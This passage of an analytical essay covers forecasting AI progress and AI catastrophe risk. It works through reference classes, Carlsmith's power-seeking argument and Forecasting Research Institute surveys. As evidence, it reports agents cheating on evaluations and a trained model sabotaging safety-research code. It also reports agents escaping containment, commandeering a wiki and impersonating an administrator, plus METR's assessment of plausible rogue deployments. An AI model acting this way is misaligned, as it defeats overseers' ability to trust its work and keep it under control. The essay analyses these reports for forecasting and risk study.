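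Claude did no better when asked about a 40-day window. It gave a 0.05% chance of a proof and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Its estimate amounts to about one chance in 220 per year, close to what someone would get by counting the years since Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. The Metaculus estimate of a 50% chance by the middle of 2035 implies about 0.9% in 40 days if the chance is the same every day, which is above Claude's 0.5% limit.

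Claude later reviewed the forecast and decided that its biggest error was failing to ask why someone would pose the question. People are more likely to ask whether a proof will appear in the next 40 days if they have heard that one exists. A forecaster who treats such a question as a random draw from the past uses the wrong reference class, as the doctor in the emergency department did.

### Wrong class, then ignored evidence

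The experts who relied on the 25-year record in 2025 erred mainly by using the wrong reference class. The count was accurate, but it covered years when only people worked on the problems, and the experts were forecasting years when AI would work on them too. Bad luck is a weaker explanation, because it doesn't account well for why a second, harder problem was solved ten weeks after the first.

It was possible to predict this in 2025, since a quarter of the experts gave it at least even odds of happening by 2030. But some of them may have expected AI to do everything soon, like the economists who overreacted to every signal. Their correct forecast is stronger evidence of skill if they were also right to be sceptical about something else.

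By November 2026 the more serious mistake was ignoring evidence. Someone could reasonably have started from the age of the Riemann hypothesis, but the results of September and October should have shifted that forecast a lot. It was less obvious how far to shift it. Solving 722 open problems is strong evidence that AI can solve hard problems, but the Riemann hypothesis might have been much harder than all of them. Given what was known then, a 5% or 10% chance of a solution within the year would have been a sensible forecast.

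A mathematics department would have made a wrong decision if it had read the median of 20% by 2030 as "it won't happen" and made no plans for it, though none of these forecasts was a wrong decision in itself.

### What counts as solved

Some of the low forecasts from 2025 may turn out to be only technically correct. Under the rule in the appendix to the study by Murphy and colleagues, the question resolves "yes" if the Clay Institute credibly reports that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify that AI helped substantially. If the help is in doubt, a majority of five specialists must agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI. The question resolves "no" if the Clay Institute makes no such report in time.

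Under its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the Clay Mathematics Institute will consider a solution only if it appeared in an approved outlet at least two years earlier and mathematicians around the world have generally accepted it. So a solution published in autumn 2026 could not qualify before autumn 2028. The Poincaré conjecture took more than seven years, and a delay that long would push a decision past the 2030 deadline as well.

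LEAP's rule requires a report of a solution, not a prize, so the full wait may not be necessary. On 4 December 2026 the Clay Mathematics Institute, in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), called the announcement that a Riemann proof "had been found and formally verified" a moment of enormous historic significance. That could count as the report LEAP requires. But the institute also wrote that a rigorous human understanding of the proof is still to come and that an unhurried evaluation remains valuable, and it referred to "claims" that the Navier–Stokes problem is settled. Under its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018), only the institute can change or interpret the rules, so it could also shorten the process.

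The scores depend heavily on the reading. Mayland gave only 2% for 2027 because of the two-year rule. His Brier penalty will be 0.0004 on a strict reading and 0.96 on a lenient one. For the median expert's 10%, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.81. Neither score would measure how well someone had predicted AI's mathematical ability. Many other low forecasters also cited the rule, so the published median reflects both doubts about AI and the effect of the rule. Mayland's 40% for 2030, twice the median, is a better sign of what he expected from AI. Hassabis's statement was the biggest influence on that forecast. A company other than Hassabis's solved Navier–Stokes about 20 months after the statement.

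### Mechanisms that ran too fast

Statements from company leaders have often been less reliable. In 2016 John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. The LEAP researchers estimate that they provided about 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States at the end of 2024. Also in 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, deep learning would read scans better than they could. Nine years later, American hospitals were still short of radiologists.

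Both predictions relied on a mechanism that worked. Engineers built cars that could drive themselves in some cities and software that was good at finding disease in images. But replacing drivers or doctors also required handling rare situations, satisfying regulators, settling legal responsibility and automating the rest of the job, all by the deadline.

Something similar happened in drug discovery. A 2024 study that Murphy and colleagues cite found that drugs discovered with AI passed the first phase of clinical trials 80% to 90% of the time, compared with a historical rate of roughly 40% to 65%. In the second phase, the first serious test of whether a drug works, about 40% passed, which is close to the rate for other drugs. The sample was small, but extending the first-phase result to the whole process would have been far too optimistic.

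Murphy and colleagues concluded from several studies in 2025 that AI's overall effect on employment was also still small when the panel began, although one study found signs of a significant fall in entry-level hiring in the most exposed occupations. Leaders of AI companies were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. But the average expert on the panel gave only a 23% chance that progress by the end of 2030 would best match a "rapid" scenario in which AI can compete with the best human minds, and a 28% chance that it would best match a "slow" one.

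Mechanisms may work fastest where a computer can check the answer and nobody has to approve the result. Some forecasters who gave high probabilities on the Millennium Prize question made this argument in advance, noting that mathematics is verifiable. Self-driving taxis, by contrast, have to wait for factories, city governments and insurers. This explanation fits the cases here, but there are few of them, and it would be easy to find another pattern that fits equally well.

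Mayland's forecasts apply the same idea. He was more optimistic than the median expert about AI solving a prize problem by 2030, but less optimistic about driverless taxis, because he expected regulation and manufacturing to slow them down. He predicted that they would provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030, which is almost exactly what doubling 0.27% every year gives. The median expert's forecast of 7.3% for 2027 requires the share to triple every year. The 2027 figures will show whether the doubling trend or the median expert's forecast was closer.

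### Revisions in 2026

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before the mathematical results of the autumn, LEAP repeated one of its first questions. It asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in about nine months the average expert's answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. But three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

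The same survey asked about the length of software tasks that AI could complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this by how long the tasks take a human expert. When the survey opened, the best system could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours 80% of the time. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

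The experts' long-range forecast implied slower progress than their short-range one. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, and at that pace AI would reach eight-hour tasks in autumn 2027. But the median expert expected this in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. Both groups may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown. The median expert also gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this to happen in 2050 if it happens at all.

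The Riemann proof led forecasters to revise much faster. Within about a week, prices on a real-money prediction market for whether P versus NP, another Millennium Prize Problem, would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. By Bayes' rule, moving from 5% to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19. A proof that almost nobody expected could be that strong if it was much more likely in a world where AI was also about to solve P versus NP. Mowshowitz thought the jump was an overreaction, partly because the old price had been too low.

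The new prices were also inconsistent with each other. Traders were giving a 16% chance that someone would resolve the problem and have the solution verified in the remaining 37 days of 2026. If that rate held, the chance by the end of 2027 would be about 85%. Mowshowitz thought the 37-day price was too high and the prices for 2029 and later were too low.

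## Base rates and mechanisms in arguments about AI catastrophe

Forecasters who doubted that AI would soon solve famous mathematical problems learned within about a year that they were wrong. People who forecast whether AI will destroy humanity this century cannot check their forecasts that quickly. Those who think the risk is tiny mostly reason from the historical record, while those who think it is large mostly reason from a mechanism by which AI could destroy humanity.

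### The argument from the record

The case for low risk is that AI is a technology, and none of the thousands of technologies people have invented has ended humanity. People have also predicted the end of the world many times, and they have always been wrong. By this reasoning, the chance that AI will end the world is very small.

AI is a technology, but it also belongs to other classes, and the argument from older technologies works only if "technology" is the relevant class. Most technologies do nothing until someone uses them, whereas AI agents choose their own steps towards a goal, and companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at almost everything. The record of older technologies can't show whether this difference is dangerous, just as the record of concrete dams can't show how a new material will behave.

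No technology has ended humanity, but the strength of this evidence depends on which technologies one counts. If one counts 10,000 inventions, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 10,002 chance of ending humanity. If one counts only five that transformed society, it gives 1 in 7. That 14% comes mostly from the rule's starting assumption of 50%, so it isn't a serious estimate of the risk from AI. But five cases are also far too few to support an estimate of 0.1%. Reaching a figure that low by counting requires treating inventions like the zip and the bicycle as evidence about AI.

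Failed predictions of doom are better evidence, because they show how easily people produce alarming arguments. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and they didn't. But even if 100 such predictions have failed, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1% chance of coming true. Getting down to 0.12%, the median forecast of one group of sceptics, would take more than 800 failures comparable to the AI prediction. Including religious prophecies could bring the total that high, but they have little in common with an argument about how engineers train software. Some failures are also hard to score. One of those sceptics cited the Y2K computer bug, which did little damage after programmers had spent years fixing it.

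The record is a good reason to start from a low probability, but it doesn't determine whether that probability should be 1% or 0.001%.

### The argument from a mechanism

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the opposite argument into six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the probability that each premise would be true by 2070, given that the ones before it were.

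| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power would help them | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
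| This continues until humanity has permanently lost almost all its power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term prospects | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The premises about capability and incentives have become harder to dispute. METR (2026) reported that AI agents could recreate complex programs, including some that would take people weeks, without seeing the source code. Sceptics can still reply that AI may struggle with physical work, or that people may decide not to use it widely.

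New evidence also bears on whether safe systems are much harder to build. Developers train a model by rewarding answers that score well, which aren't always the answers they want. A model that scores well by cheating is rewarded too. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR's finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks", often in elaborate ways, and links the cheating to this kind of training.

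An experiment that Anthropic reported in November 2025 suggests a possible connection between cheating on tests and seeking power, though the two are very different. Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat at coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where those tricks worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of tests. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but the other bad behaviour mostly disappeared, which suggests that a fairly simple remedy may help.

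Agents have also exceeded their limits outside such experiments. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, counts three major incidents in which agents escaped the software meant to contain them and took unauthorised actions. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to help one another solve tasks. They also impersonated an administrator by replacing one letter of the username with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it makes software sound human. That objection is fair, but Carlsmith's argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that more resources and less interference help with almost any goal, and this doesn't require malice. The wiki agents' behaviour fits that idea, although the damage was far below $1 trillion.

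There is much less evidence that such behaviour could grow until humanity lost control. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents there plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission. But the agents couldn't have made these highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. METR expected that to change substantially within months. It also disclosed that companies could have withdrawn from the exercise silently, and that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central to its assessment.

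The last premise depends partly on values. Some people think AI could become the main force in the world without this being a disaster, for instance if humans and AI gradually merged.

A sceptic can reach a very low figure without finding any premise absurd. Suppose someone accepts Carlsmith's numbers for capability, incentives and the final premise, but gives 10%, 30% and 10% to the other three. Multiplying all six gives about 0.15%. Someone who gives those three 60%, 80% and 60% gets 14%, nearly 100 times as much. The calculation also leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as people using AI to make weapons.

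### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the choice of class

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson began with the history of economic growth. By his rough figures, the human economy doubled every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry, so growth sped up about 250-fold and then 67-fold. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But farming and industry had spread across many societies, and no single inventor took over the world, so Hanson expected AI to spread among many competing owners too.

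Yudkowsky thought this history was a poor guide because human brains had barely changed during it, whereas an AI that could improve its own design would also get better at improving it. He pointed instead to evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain produced a species that went to the Moon. He thought one project's AI might leave all the others behind in weeks or less. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky relied on new concepts that nobody had tested on more familiar cases.

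Events so far fit Hanson's picture better in one respect. Two rival companies solved Millennium Prize Problems ten weeks apart, which would be surprising if one project had left the rest far behind. But this doesn't test what would happen once AI could redesign itself without people, which was Yudkowsky's main concern. Hanson's reference class also has only two jumps in growth. By Yudkowsky's own test, either class offers only an analogy, because AI differs from the members of each at least as much as they differ from one another.

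The table compares the main candidates.

| Reference class | What the record suggests | Main doubt about using it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| All technologies | Almost no chance of extinction | Few could pursue a goal on their own |
| Technologies that transformed society | No extinctions, but sometimes long periods of harm | Very few cases |
| Predictions of doom | Perhaps 1% or less | The figure depends on which predictions one counts |
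| Species facing a more capable one | Extinction for anything from under 2% to about two thirds | No other species designed or trained humans |
| Industrial accidents | Many local disasters, then recovery | A factory can't copy itself or resist closure |

The range for species is so wide because the base rate depends on which animals one counts. About two thirds of the genera of mammals heavier than 44 kg disappeared between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago as humans spread, though climate change probably contributed. Yet fewer than 2% of known mammal species have died out since 1500.

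Industrial accidents suggest that the danger from AI will be real but limited. A gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, but engineers could still study what went wrong and make other factories safer. Such accidents are probably a good guide to errors in AI systems that run hospitals or power grids, but a worse one to a system that makes itself hard to switch off, because people might not get a chance to learn from the accident.

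### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a careful case that AI belongs in the class of general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into products, and the slow work of adopting those products and reorganising around them. A model can therefore improve quickly while its effects on society remain gradual. They recommend making society more resilient, and warn that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

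In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's forecasters replied that AI would begin to improve itself within two to ten years. They expected the resulting systems to be so capable that arguments about what AI can't do would no longer matter. This reply addresses the weakest part of the case for slow diffusion, because a hospital may take ten years to adopt a new model, but the company that built it can use it for research the same day. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

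The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. She objects that this is the wrong question, because AI could affect jobs gradually and still change human life more than earlier technologies did.

The LessWrong post *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* (May 2026) accepts that AI belongs in the class of normal technologies but disputes that this should comfort people. It argues that agriculture worsened health for thousands of years before it brought benefits, and that industry raised death rates in British towns for decades. The claim that technology improves lives is true over centuries, but it leaves out the people who lived through the transition. Vaccines and modern sanitation are exceptions, because they helped people almost immediately. The author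 gives odds of 2 to 1 that, even if superintelligent AI has led to a fairly good future by 2040, people will widely agree that it was clearly harmful for a time.

The evidence for the broader pattern is thin. To find examples beyond agriculture and industry, the author asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations, then asked whether each had plausibly harmed the people it first affected, which the author admits was a leading question. One reader replied that electricity and telecommunications had spread much more smoothly. Still, agriculture and industry are enough to show that comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution does not imply that everyone will be fine. They are weak evidence about extinction, since humanity survived both. The author also wonders whether the arrival of a smarter species might be a better reference class.

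### Whether to use a number at all

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject all these classes as a source of probabilities. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways, and that none of them works here. Past cases don't help because nothing similar has happened. Theory doesn't help either, because nobody has a theory of how societies build and govern AI comparable to the one that lets astronomers extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones. That leaves personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

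Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good track record would help. They compare two forecasters who both always know the true probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that if the two forecast different sets of events, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to reliably identify the better one with the logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates very small risks.

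That conclusion is too strong, because one can also group forecasts by the probability given. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, and by the rule of three that would be good evidence that the forecaster exaggerates. It wouldn't show whether the forecaster also exaggerates the risk from AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right about that.

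Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using numbers in policy is strongest when the policy places a heavy burden on people. Their example is restricting the open release of AI models, where those affected could reasonably ask for a better justification than a guess. But a government that refuses to use any probability still has to decide what to do. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that governments don't worry much about alien invasions, which is sensible only because an invasion is so improbable. If the risk from AI could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, the cost-loss rule supports minor precautions across the whole range but doesn't settle whether to take the more burdensome ones.

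### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought 22 people together in April and May 2023 to find out why they disagreed about that risk. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Participants read background material, argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view.

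The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were paying more attention to AI risk, so even this small shift was partly a response to the news. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose.

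Each group could explain the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone did not account for their disagreement. They also agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the sceptics' median estimate of the year by which AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

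Some of the gap came from the definition of catastrophe and the deadline. The sceptics gave a 1% chance, and the concerned group a 32% chance, that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The two groups gave fairly similar chances, 30% and 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a huge loss of population or very low well-being within the next thousand years.

The two groups also started from different reference classes. According to a Forecasting Research Institute summary, the sceptics were somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the large mammals that humans had driven to extinction. It also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. One participant listed as a point in the sceptics' favour that arguments of this kind are often wrong.

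### The questions that might have changed their minds

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their forecasts. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. The table gives median answers for six of them.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk by 2100 if it happens: concerned | Risk by 2100 if it happens: sceptics |
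|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Specialists accept a theoretical solution to controlling AI's goals | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
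| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

No question was decisive. For each group, the most informative questions were about whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics would hardly react if the safety researchers became less worried, so answering that question could leave the groups further apart.

The best question for reducing disagreement was whether evaluators such as METR would find dangerous abilities. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned person, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to remove only about 5% of the disagreement. Most of that reduction would come from a "no", which would reassure the concerned group. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the probability of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%, which is still far below the concerned group's 25%.

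Most of the questions are still open because the deadline is the end of 2030. The mathematical one is the clearest exception, since AI has now solved problems far more famous than the question required. Both groups had given this a probability of 20% or less, but they had said in advance that it would barely change their forecasts of catastrophe. The year's biggest surprise about AI's abilities therefore did little to settle their dispute. Someone could reasonably decide now that it should have counted for more, since it makes slow timelines less plausible, but that would be a judgment made after the fact.

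No evaluator appears to have formally answered the question about dangerous abilities. METR's report on early 2026 suggests a partial yes, since it found small rogue deployments plausible, but the question also requires AI to succeed in evading shutdown outside a company's control. If a sceptic now gave a yes by 2030 a 50% chance instead of 1%, the risk of catastrophe under the group's conditional forecasts would rise fivefold, from about 0.11% to 0.55%, but would still be far below 20%.

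### Estimates of extinction and smaller harms

Larger surveys show a similar split. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even though the institute paid participants for persuading others.

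It also found that the people who were best at predicting other participants' views gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. This is only weak evidence for the lower estimates, because skill at predicting opinions may not carry over to predicting events. When the institute later scored the short-run questions, accuracy was not correlated with estimates of extinction risk. The track records so far therefore give no reason to prefer either group.

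Selection may have raised the experts' estimates. Readers of the announcement noted that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes such risks very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The wording of a question can matter even more. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. Wording probably had less effect on people who had thought about the subject for years, but nobody in that discussion could say how much less.

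The newest figures come from LEAP, the regular panel of experts, which asked in May and June 2026 about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts for the panel's slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and its rapid scenario, in which AI in 2030 at least matches the best people.

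| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

With faster progress, the forecast is five times as high for 2100 and about 12 times as high for 2030. These forecasts can't be compared directly with the 0.12% and 20% from the study of 22 people, because a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion survivors. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert attributes about two thirds of the risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI.

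People who doubt that AI will cause extinction may still expect it to do serious harm. LEAP also asked about a single event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public. Most of the forecasters expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, which is what one would expect from the reference class of industrial accidents. The experts and superforecasters agree that AI will probably do serious damage, but disagree more about whether anything would stop it from getting worse.

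### How the gap could narrow

The soundness formula shows how far apart the two groups in the 2023 study were. Suppose, as an illustration, that AI has a 40% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if the mechanism argument is sound, and a 0.1% chance if it isn't. If s is the probability that the argument is sound, then:

risk = 0.4 × s + 0.001 × (1 − s)

A forecast of 20% then implies that s is about 50%, and a forecast of 0.12% implies that it is about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. Nobody in the study gave these values of s, and the lower one depends heavily on the risk assumed if the argument is unsound. If that risk were 0.12% instead of 0.1%, the sceptics' forecast would imply that the argument had no chance of being sound. But 1 in 2,000 is a very confident rejection of an argument that many specialists accept. A sceptic who gave it a 1% chance would have to forecast about 0.5%, four times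 the group's median.

The sceptics could defend their figure by pointing out that the argument has several steps. If three steps each have an 8% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 0.05%. But the sceptics would need a reason to doubt each step that strongly even after accepting the others, and the evidence of cheating makes such strong doubt harder to justify for the step about training.

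The next table shows how the same evidence would affect the two groups.

| Evidence | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.12% |
| Ten times as likely if the argument is sound | 36% | 0.3% |
| Ten times as likely if it is unsound | 3.7% | 0.10% |

Alarming evidence more than doubles the sceptics' forecast but widens the percentage-point gap between the sceptics and the concerned group. Reassuring evidence nearly closes that gap, because the concerned group's forecast has much further to fall. Raising the sceptics' forecast to 20% would take evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 2,000.

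Researchers could test whether models that cheat also try to gain resources or avoid shutdown when doing so doesn't help with their task. The step from cheating to seeking power becomes much more plausible if they do this across many companies and training methods, and less plausible if better grading removes the cheating and everything that comes with it. Evaluators can also keep measuring whether an agent that escapes could survive a serious attempt to shut it down.

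How people respond to warnings will also provide evidence, since many sceptics expect society to act before a disaster becomes irreversible. In LEAP's 2026 survey, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count towards the forecast because the models were already public, but it shows that a government can act within days when it wants to. The sceptics' case would be stronger if governments and companies also acted against dangers that were costly to fix.

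Years without visible trouble from AI count as evidence against the mechanism argument only if it implies trouble then. Someone who expects dangerous systems to make visible attempts to gain power by 2030 should lower their forecast if none occur. But someone who expects such systems to behave well until they are strong enough to win would learn almost nothing from quiet years, because they would expect them whether or not the systems are dangerous. Both groups would have to write down their predictions now for the next few years to be informative.
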